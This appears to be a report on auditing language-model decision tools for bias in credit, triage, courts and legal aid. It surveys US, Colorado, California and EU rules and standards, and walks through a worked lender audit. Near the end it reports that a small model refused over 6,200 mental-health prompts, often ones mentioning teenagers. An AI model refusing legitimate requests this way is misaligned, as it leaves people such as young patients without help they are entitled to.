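In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It warned that biased training data could lead to discriminatory results, but concentrated on competence, confidentiality, honesty to courts and fees. The State Bar of California addressed bias more directly in its 2023 guidance, telling lawyers to consider possible bias when they use AI to screen potential clients or employees. It suggested that firms set up ways to identify and address bias, but didn't prescribe a test.

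The duties compare as follows:

| User | Main rule | Duty to look for bias |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital | 45 CFR 92.210 | Reasonable efforts to identify risky tools and mitigate the risk |
| California court staff | Rule 10.430 | Reasonable steps to remove biased content |
| California judge deciding a case | Standard 10.80 | Advice only |
| California agency with a pretrial risk tool | 2019 statute | Validation at least every three years, with published information on bias |
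| US lawyer | State conduct rules | Usually none beyond avoiding discrimination |

Laws that apply to any service provider, such as the UK's Equality Act, can cover a law firm that uses a biased intake model. They make the firm liable for discrimination but let it choose how to check the model for bias.

### Whether testing should come before use

The main argument for a duty to test is that nobody can enforce a ban on discriminatory use by reading outputs one at a time. A judge sees only one version of each defendant's file and may not notice bias that would be obvious across 2,000 pairs of versions. The defendant has no way of finding it. The harm can also spread to later decisions. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, found that release before trial reduced convictions, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded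 guilty.

Rules should require evidence of accuracy as well as a bias test, because a good result on the bias test alone could make an unsuitable system look respectable. The models in the JudiFair study, for example, would have been too inaccurate for sentencing even if they had treated every group equally. A paired-input bias test does not need an answer key, so it can be used even if past court sentences are too biased to serve as one.

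A legislature or ministry could compromise judicial independence by deciding which tools judges may consult, since that might influence their rulings. But a judicial council could set the requirement itself, as California's did with Rule 10.430, and publish the results without telling any judge how to decide a case.

Cost is the most serious objection to bias audits in legal aid. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. An intake model could let a small office answer more people, but an expensive audit might lead the office to abandon the model. Those additional people would then get no help, which could be worse than a small gap between groups.

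Offices that use the same model, prompt and intake form could share the cost of a single audit, since it would cover all of them. A modest paired-input test and regular checks of who gets turned away may be enough for an intake tool if a person reviews its rejections. A tool that influences bail or sentencing warrants a full independent audit before use, because a defendant cannot get back weeks spent in jail.

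## General laws on automated decisions and technical standards

Banks, hospitals and law firms that hire in New York City may fall under Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The law doesn't cover loans, treatment or legal advice, but it has produced a public record of what happens when a legislature orders audits.

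### What Local Law 144 requires

In New York City, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure one is done. The city does not license auditors, but an auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

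The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The employer publishes the results on its website, along with the source of the data, the size of each group and the number of people whose group is unknown. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, whereas Colorado's draft rule for life insurers depends on inferred race.

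If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median of the whole sample. This can make a tool look fairer than it is in use, because the impact ratio usually falls as the cut-off rises. For two groups of equal size with bell-shaped scores and averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the ratio is 0.82 at the median, the only cut-off the law requires auditors to test, but 0.64 if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants.

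The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. One argument for this is that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb and discrimination law can excuse a justified disparity. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how the law is meant to work through disclosure. Job seekers can avoid employers with poor results, which gives employers and vendors a reason to improve. But a published disparity can also help someone sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Some employers may therefore prefer not to publish.

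### Whether it covers a language model

The city's guidance does not mention language models, but its definition covers some uses of them. To meet it, a tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to make a prediction or classification, as a language model does when it rates résumés from 1 to 5.

The tool must also substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a bank gives the model's rating 40% of the weight and an interview and a skills test 30% each, but not if it gives the rating 30% and the interview 40%, even though the model and prompt are the same.

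A model that only summarises résumés probably falls outside the rules too, because they cover simplified outputs such as scores, tags and rankings. But a recruiter who reads only the summaries may depend on the model as heavily as one who uses its scores or rankings.

### What the published audits show

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. They could not conclude that the others were breaking the law, because an employer might use no such tool, have decided that its tool was not covered, or have posted the report where nobody could find it. They call this "null compliance".

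In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In the earlier study, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one of its ratios is low.

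In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone of unknown group belonged to the group in question:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%) and 50% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.90. If 50 more applicants gave no race, the Black selection rate could be as low as 90/250 (if all 50 were Black and rejected) or as high as 140/250 (if all 50 were Black and selected). The ratio could then range from 0.72 to 1.12. Under the assumption that gives the lowest ratio, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that applicants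 of unknown race had the same demographic make-up as the rest.

Employers with too little historical data may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. The city sets no standard for test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results gave no information about the tool. Even with well-made test data, the impact ratio may not measure what readers expect. If an auditor submits identical résumés under different names, the ratio measures whether the tool treats them equally, not how real applicants fare.

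Enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

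The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, with more money and staff under a new commissioner. Better enforcement alone would not close the gap in the definition, because employers can still decide how much weight to give a tool's output.

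### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would have covered decisions on credit, insurance, healthcare and legal services as well as jobs. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in effect. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 to replace it.

| | 2024 act, repealed | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
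|---|---|---|
| Main duty of a deployer | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice before use and an explanation after an adverse decision |
| Looking for bias | Risk management programme and impact assessments | No express duty |
| When it applies | The system is a substantial factor in the decision | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

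Under the new act, the lender in the running example would have to tell applicants that it uses a model. If it denied a loan, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the model's role. An applicant could have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, which the lender would have to provide where commercially reasonable. The lender would also have to keep compliance records for at least three years.

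Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI act removes the exemption banks had, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. Organisations covered by federal medical privacy law remain largely exempt, and insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules generally count as compliant. The new act excludes tools that only summarise information for human review.

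Polis had criticised the 2024 act's "complex compliance regime" when signing it, and businesses objected to the cost. Another argument for the change is that applicants can use the new rights, whereas an impact assessment might sit in a file without helping anyone. For example, if the model misread a monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500, the applicant can find the mistake and have it corrected.

The argument for the old duties is that individual rights, like case-by-case review in court, rarely expose a pattern of bias. If the model penalises an applicant's name, the applicant will find no error to correct, because the name is accurate and the act does not require a company to correct scores or predictions.

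Goodwin expects many companies to test anyway. The new act divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to fault, and voids contracts that shift one party's liability to the other. A lender with a good audit could more easily show that another party was at fault. This incentive to test is weaker than a legal duty because it depends on someone suing, and the act itself gives individuals no right to sue.

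A lawsuit could also delay the start date. The AI company x.AI sued over the 2024 act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce that act or any replacement while the court considered an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* reported that x.AI intended to challenge the replacement too.

### California and the federal effort to override state laws

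California has started to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry could help California avoid a weakness in New York City's system, which does not check auditors' competence. Neither law appears to require a lender or hospital to commission a bias audit.

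California's employment rules give employers a reason to commission a bias audit. Since October 2025, state regulations have made evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant claims that an automated system discriminated. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules facing employers there as increasingly complex.

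From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations require businesses to give notice, explain the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out when automated technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. The underlying privacy act exempts most data covered by federal financial or medical privacy law, so at a bank or hospital the new duties may matter more for job applicants than for borrowers or patients.

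President Trump has tried to stop state AI laws. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. His administration also asked Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate had rejected an earlier attempt by 99 to 1 in July 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override since. In May 2026, Goodwin observed that the administration's efforts had not slowed state lawmaking.

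### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Several uses in finance, medicine and justice qualify:

| Field | High-risk | Outside these categories | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Judging a person's creditworthiness | Company loans, fraud detection | 2 December 2027 |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for people in life and health insurance | Car and home insurance | 2 December 2027 |
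| Medicine | Triage of emergency patients | Appointment scheduling | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | AI in devices that need an outside safety assessment | Devices that need no such assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Justice | Helping a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law | Purely administrative court work, a law firm's own research | 2 December 2027 |

Most of these duties were due in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late.

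According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 will be subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A lender could launch its model in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years if it made no substantial change. If it introduced a new prompt or model version, its duties would depend on whether that counted as a substantial change.

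The Act puts most duties on the provider. A lender that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for judging creditworthiness becomes the provider of that tool and takes on those duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A lender should check the original provider's terms for this restriction before building the tool.

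### What Article 10 asks about bias

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

The article suits a company that trains its own scorecard, but a lender that rents a language model has not seen the text it learned from. For systems developed without training a model, the article applies only to the testing data. It is unclear whether a system made by prompting someone else's trained model counts as one of these. If it does, the lender would examine its test files, for example to check whether they include enough older applicants.

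*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act does not define "bias" and that Article 10 covers a system's input data, whereas fairness metrics mostly measure its outputs. The Act regulates biased outputs directly only when a system keeps learning after its release and its outputs could influence its later inputs. A provider could therefore examine its data carefully and still supply a model that penalises people with certain names.

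Other articles partly fill the gap. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination, and to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. The technical documentation must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts. A credit provider would find it hard to meet these requirements without testing outputs, but it chooses the metric and the threshold itself.

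### Why no metric settles legality

In the running example, the lender's impact ratio is 0.75, but a paired-input test finds no gap. Whether the lender has discriminated indirectly depends on whether it can justify its income rule, so neither result settles the question.

Meding makes the same point more generally, on the grounds that courts weigh fundamental rights against each other case by case. A free choice of metric also allows d-hacking, which means picking the metric that makes a system look less discriminatory.

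A compulsory metric would make such cherry-picking harder but would suit some uses badly. Equal approval rates might be a sensible starting point for a loan product, but equal rates of urgent classification would make little sense in an emergency department where one group arrives with more serious conditions. A lender could instead follow Singapore's Veritas method, choosing and justifying its own metric, and also report the others. Complying with the AI Act would not exempt the lender from equality law, which still applies to the model's outputs.

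### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty in Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit or for life and health insurance, including private banks. Meding, however, describes the duty as limited to public bodies.

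The bank has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It then reports the results to the supervising authority. Under the 2026 amendment, the bank can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire template.

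Nothing in this list requires the bank to run a test. The bank could write that older applicants might face unfair denials without measuring whether they do. A bias audit would replace that statement with an estimate, such as a gap of 1 point with an equivalence bound of 2 points.

### Sensitive data under Article 4a

EU data protection law places extra restrictions on special categories of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditors can use data on them under the ordinary rules.

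The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, extends this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The amendment entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A lender can therefore already use the permission, if it meets these conditions:

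- The use is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The lender limits reuse, protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
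- Its records explain why it needed the data.

National Law Review reported in January that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping the strict necessity requirement, and the final text includes it. Under this requirement, a lender running a bias audit would struggle to justify using applicants' real ethnicity in a paired-input test, which needs only invented cues. But the lender can explain why comparing approval rates across ethnic groups requires real data.

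Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop the lender from sending ethnicity records to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead write the analysis code and have the lender's staff run it and send back only the totals. This protects applicants' privacy, but the auditor has to trust the lender's data.

Article 4a only gives permission. The European Union added a sentence to make clear that the article does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

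### What the technical standards specify

The laws rarely specify how to test, so organisations turn to technical standards. Most come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), working with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Document | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
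| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits | Which bias test to run and what result is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Sources of bias, and measures such as equal selection rates and equalised odds | Which measure to choose. It is a technical report and contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Ways to reduce unwanted bias throughout the development of models that classify cases or predict numbers | How to treat free text, and how small a gap must be |
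| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Four continuing tasks (govern, map, measure, manage), including an evaluation of bias with documented results | Metrics, thresholds and sample sizes |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard for which companies commonly seek certification. A certificate means that an outside body has checked how the organisation manages AI, but not necessarily that anyone has compared how a lender's model treats two groups. A buyer should therefore also ask for the results of bias tests.

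The two documents on bias come closer to describing an audit method, but they suit a credit scorecard better than a language model. A lender could apply them to outputs such as "approve", "refer" and "deny", though they offer much less help in checking whether denial letters are vaguer for one group.

NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI deals with language models directly. It suggests measuring performance across demographic groups and testing with counterfactual prompts, the idea behind the paired-input test. It also suggests applying ordinary fairness metrics to any category or number that a business process derives from the model's text. These measures are voluntary, but under the repealed Colorado act, a company could have shown reasonable care partly by following NIST's framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from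 the framework.

European standards will carry more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, and updated the request in 2025. The drafts include one on managing bias and another on dataset quality. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

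That presumption applies only to the AI Act. If a rejected applicant sued the lender for discrimination, the lender could show that it had followed the standard, but the court would still have to decide whether its income rule was justified.

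## An audit procedure from legal duty to report

A bias audit supports a decision about a model, so the first step is establishing who will decide what. In the running example, the lender wants a language model to start reading loan applications in January 2027, and its head of credit must approve or stop the launch. All the lender's figures in this section are invented.

### From the model's use to the tests

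The auditor begins by describing how the model will be used and whom it affects. The lender expects 50,000 applications a year for car and home improvement loans, about 12,000 of them from Black applicants. Underwriters will decide the applications the model refers to them, but nobody will review its denials before the letters go out. The model also processes information about people who never applied, such as a spouse whose salary appears on a joint bank statement.

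The auditor then lists the legal duties that apply to that use. This lender works only in the United States, and some of its customers live in New Jersey. Regulation B covers all its loans, the Fair Housing Act covers the home improvement loans, and New Jersey's rules on unequal outcomes cover the loans it makes there. Each duty needs its own test:

| Duty | Example | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
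| Treat people equally whatever their group | Regulation B, UK Equality Act | Paired-input test | Gap in denial rates, with its equivalence bound |
| Give true and specific reasons | Regulation B | Rerun denied files with the cited fact changed | Share of denials that become approvals, by group |
| Justify unequal outcomes | Fair Housing Act, New Jersey's rules, EU and UK indirect discrimination | Compare approval rates, then search for less discriminatory alternatives | Rates, impact ratio, and the performance and gap of each alternative |
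| Avoid discouraging applicants | Regulation B | Paired conversations with the chatbot | Share of discouraging replies, by group |
| Look for clinical tools that could discriminate | US rule 45 CFR 92.210 | Paired-input test, and error rates by group | Gap for each type of complaint |
| Publish selection rates for hiring tools | New York's Local Law 144 | Compare selection rates | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined |

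The lender has no chatbot, so it needs only the first three tests.

### Fixing the plan before the test

For the paired-input test, the auditor draws recent applications at random. When the auditor runs 300 of them twice unchanged, 7% of the decisions differ. Changing the names may add some disagreement, so the auditor expects decisions to differ in about 8% of pairs. The lender has set a tolerance of 1 percentage point for the gap between groups. If the model treats both groups equally, about 6,900 pairs would give the audit an 80% chance of ruling out a gap that large, so the auditor rounds up to 7,000.

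The auditor runs each file through the system twice, once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black name of the same sex. Half the files use men's names and half use women's, so the auditor can also report results for combinations of race and sex. Separate tests cover Hispanic names, Asian names, addresses and dialect.

The plan states what the lender will do after each possible result:

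| | Equivalence bound within 1 point | Bound above 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| No significant gap | Launch | Test 7,000 more files, once |
| Significant gap | Find the cause and repair it if possible | Repair and retest |

The word "once" means the lender can't keep adding files until the result looks good. An outside reviewer checks and dates the plan before the first run.

### Testing the whole system

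The auditor next checks that the audit can detect bias. The auditor gives a copy of the system an extra instruction to deny borderline applicants with Black names, then confirms that the test finds the resulting gap.

The test files should follow the same path as real applications. At the lender, software extracts text from the bank statements, adds the prompt, sends everything to the provider and turns the reply into a decision. If the software cannot read a reply, it marks the application "refer". Each stage could affect one group more than another, and a test that sends neat text straight to the model would miss those differences.

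Auditors need to handle unreadable replies carefully. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of 248,400 replies, 251 did not follow the required format. For one model, these failures clustered by founder type and by hour, so discarding them would have biased the result. Facchini recovered all 251 with a fixed rule.

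The underwriters are part of the system too, so in a trial month before launch, they decide the applications the model refers to them, and the auditor compares their final decisions by group.

### What the lender finds and repairs

The table gives the results of the first audit and of a retest on 7,000 new files after the repairs. Each pair of counts shows how often the model denied only the version with the Black name and only the version with the white name:

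| Names | First audit, counts | Gap (points) | Retest, counts | Gap (points) | Retest, equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 399 and 231 | 2.4 | 252 and 245 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Men's | 250 and 110 | 4.0 | 127 and 124 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Women's | 149 and 121 | 0.8 | 125 and 121 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first gap, 2.4 points, is far too large to be due to chance (McNemar's statistic is about 45). Over a year, it would mean roughly 290 extra denials of Black applicants. Most of the gap is among men, which separate audits of race and sex would not have shown. Under the plan, the lender cannot launch.

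The lender's software replaces every name with an application number before the model reads the file. The lender could instead tell the model to ignore names, but such instructions did not work reliably in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

Removing names does not narrow the approval gap for home improvement loans, where the model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants because of the lender's minimum income. The lender finds that a limit on debt payments relative to income predicts repayment just as well and brings the rates to 59% and 50%, so it applies the new rule to everyone. A special loan programme for a disadvantaged group is hardly an option, because the new Regulation B practically ends such programmes at for-profit lenders, according to NCLC.

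The lender makes both repairs before the retest, because a retest covers only the version tested. The gap is now 0.1 points and the bound is inside the tolerance. The disagreement rate is 7.1%, close to the noise floor, as it should be if the model no longer receives the names. In the test of reasons, correcting the cited problem turns 87% of denials into approvals for white applicants and 86% for Black applicants.

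The result for dialect is weaker. A person has to rewrite each applicant's explanation, so the plan allowed for only 1,000 pairs and a tolerance of 2.5 points. The test finds no significant gap, with a bound of 2.2 points. The head of credit approves the launch but has underwriters check a random sample of denials each week.

After launch, the auditor sends 500 new pairs through the live system every month, which also checks that the software still removes the names. One month's pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.3 points or more, while a year's pairs together can detect gaps of about 1 point. To limit false alarms over twelve monthly tests, the lender uses a significance threshold of 0.004 for each. It also tracks complaints, the underwriters' reversals and actual approval rates.

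### A hospital triage assistant and a legal aid intake tool

The same steps apply in other fields, but the content changes:

| | Lender | Hospital triage assistant | Legal aid intake tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful reasons for a difference | Facts that predict repayment | Sex, age or pregnancy where clinicians say it matters | Income limits, type of case and other funding rules |
| Outcome to measure | Final loan decision and its terms | Urgency level and time until a doctor sees the patient | Whether the person gets advice, a lawyer or nothing |
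| Harm of an error | Denial, or a costlier loan elsewhere | Late treatment, sometimes with permanent injury | A missed deadline, such as one for contesting an eviction |
| Available records | Repayment, but only for approved applicants | Nurses' ratings, diagnoses and admissions | Results of accepted cases, little about people turned away |

The hospital has the best records for counting errors because it usually learns what was wrong with the patient. Rating a heart attack as non-urgent is much worse than rating a sprain as urgent, so the hospital should set a stricter tolerance for the first kind of error.

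People the tool turns away disappear from the legal aid office's records, and the office can't tell a wrongful rejection from a correct one. The office can have a lawyer review a random sample of rejections without seeing the tool's answer, then compare how often the tool was wrong for each group. The office also needs test files in every language its clients use.

### Setting a tolerance when the law gives none

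A tolerance is the smallest gap the audit must rule out before the organisation relies on the model. It is not an allowance for discrimination, because no law in this field permits a certain amount of disparate treatment.

Thresholds written for other purposes can be far too loose for a paired-input test. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers would require an insurer to investigate once approval rates differ by 5 percentage points, but it compares real applicants, who may differ in legitimate ways. The test's two files differ only in the name, so no legitimate difference between applicants could explain a gap. For the lender, a 5-point gap would mean 600 extra denials of Black applicants a year.

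Converting the gap into a number of people helps the lender judge it. One point is 120 Black applicants a year, and the lender can ask how a denial would harm them, whether they would find out, and whether anyone could correct it. The people accountable for the harm, not the team that built the system, should set the acceptable gap before seeing any results.

A stricter tolerance needs many more files. No law sets these tolerances, but the table shows one way to match them to the harm, assuming that 8% of pairs disagree.

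| Harm | Example | Tolerance | Pairs needed | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and hard to undo | Emergency triage | 0.5 points | 27,400 | Independent auditor, before launch |
| Serious but correctable | Personal loans | 1 point | 6,900 | Own staff, with an independent review |
| Minor | Drafts that staff rewrite | 3 points | 760 | Own staff |

Few hospitals could write 27,400 good pairs. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the noise, so fewer pairs are enough. If the hospital still cannot meet its tolerance, it can keep a nurse's independent rating for every patient and use the model only to raise the urgency.

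### Weighting bias by harm

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, also grade uses by harm but combine the results into one score. The severe tier covers medical and legal decisions, recruitment and mental health; the moderate tier covers education, recommendations and translation; and the mild tier covers news summaries and general chatbots. They ran eight models on 12 tests, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the fairest. The overall score is a weighted average in which severe tests count three times as much as mild ones, and moderate tests twice as much.

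They conclude that the weights change the ranking substantially, because GPT-4.1 drops from 60.3 out of 100 without weights to 47.5 with them. But their published "unweighted" scores match the results of a single chatbot test, BBQ. GPT-4.1's 12 scores average 48.6 without weights, and the model ranks fifth either way. Across all eight models, weighting changes a model's average by about 3 points at most and swaps no more than two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

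The separate results are more useful than the average. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on a mental health task. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.74 on that mental health task but 0.08 on a medical test of whether misleading hints change its answers. A hospital that chose a model by its average score could pick one that does badly on medical tests because it does well as a chatbot. These models are now old, but averaging can hide the same problem in newer ones.

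Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers and weights are value judgements and that medical translation, for example, would belong in the severe tier. The risk of summarisation also depends on its use, since a faulty news summary does little harm but a faulty summary of an asylum interview could contribute to a wrongful refusal. An organisation should therefore grade each actual use by its consequences rather than by the type of task.

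### Whether people care about the size of a disparity

An auditor who ranks problems by the size of the gap between groups may not rank them as the public would. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 invented characters of different races, gender identities and political views, and had each character choose between two actions in an everyday situation. They found 506 situations where the groups' choices differed significantly. They then showed 500 US adults pairs from 306 of these cases and asked which in each pair deserved priority for a bias review.

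Across 8,010 choices, people gave larger disparities higher priority only when the groups differed in political ideology, and even then the correlation was modest (0.26). The correlation was 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity. People gave more priority to situations with higher stakes and to cases in which every character from one group made the same choice.

People may still see a difference between a gap of 1 point and one of 20. Each group had only 20 characters, so a small gap could not have been statistically significant, and every case that people saw had a fairly large gap. The study also concerned characters' choices, such as whether to make their own name tag or take a preprinted one, rather than decisions about loans or treatment.

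It does support asking affected people about consequences when setting a tolerance, but a vote would be a poor way to set one. When different participants compared the same two cases, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also accepted disparities that matched their own stereotypes. One objected to a case in which men called caregivers more often than women did, saying that women are more attentive to children. Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, including one in which every non-binary character behaved identically.

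### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the auditor tested and how far to trust the result. For the lender, it should give:

- the exact model version, the company hosting it, the test dates and the version name returned with each reply
- the full prompts, the settings and the software around the model
- how the auditor chose the files, every name and other cue, and evidence that the model detects them
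- the plan, the tolerance, the decision rule and any departure from them
- the noise floor, the result of the planted control and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect
- counts, gaps and intervals for every group and combination of groups, including inconclusive results
- all excluded files, refusals and unreadable replies, by group and with reasons
- who did the audit, who chose and paid them, and their other work for the lender or the provider
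- the date or events after which the result no longer applies

Exclusions can change a result in ways that are easy to miss. Agarwal and colleagues found no comparable white neighbourhood for about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas, so their results for that group may not apply to those applications. Mekky and colleagues found that one small model refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental health test, often when words such as "teenager" appeared. If a clinic used that model, young patients might get no answer.

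Existing reports give the least information about the auditors themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the company had selected and paid them. These were general evaluations, not bias audits, but a bias audit needs this information just as much.

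### When to audit again

An audit of a rented model can go out of date even if the lender changes nothing. Facchini repeated the investment test after a year, using identical prompts and a fixed version of GPT-4.1 under the same name, and found a significantly different pattern of effects. For example, the model's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Attending an elite university is not a protected characteristic, but a racial gap could change in the same way. The cause of the change is unclear because the first round did not record which model had answered.

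Replacing a model can also reduce bias in one result while increasing it in another. DeepSeek's older model gave funded startups about €30,000 more if the founder came from an elite university. Its successor reduced that gap to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A lender that retested only interest rates could miss a similar change in approvals.

Providers don't reliably warn their customers. Facchini read the public terms and documentation of six companies and found no contract that promised a stable model. The companies' stated notice before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, the company gave three months instead of the promised six. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for one Gemini version with a newer one. Google announced the switch in its online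 changelog, but the model's replies did not show it.

The lender should therefore repeat the full audit after:

- a new model version, a redirect or a retirement notice
- a rewritten prompt, policy rule or cut-off
- a new loan product, language or type of document
- a marked change in who applies
- an alarm from the monthly test, or a cluster of similar complaints
- a change in the law that creates a new duty
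- twelve months without any of these

After a smaller change, such as a new safety filter, the lender can start by running the monthly test early. It has to keep running that test even when no change is announced, because a vendor's promise to keep a model version the same may not cover the whole system. Anthropic's promise, for example, excludes its infrastructure, filters and default settings.

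### Audits as cover for a decision already made

An organisation can commission an audit after it has signed the contract and announced the launch, when the result is unlikely to stop the launch. New York's law similarly lets an employer publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* found reports from only 18 of 391 employers.

This is a fair criticism of any audit that cannot change the outcome. The lender's plan addresses it by specifying who decides and which results block a launch. The lender should also sign the plan before the purchase, with a right to cancel if the model fails. Outsiders can then ask whether an audit has ever led the lender to delay or alter a system.

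### When the audited party pays

A company that pays for its own audit has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. Good experimental evidence of this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

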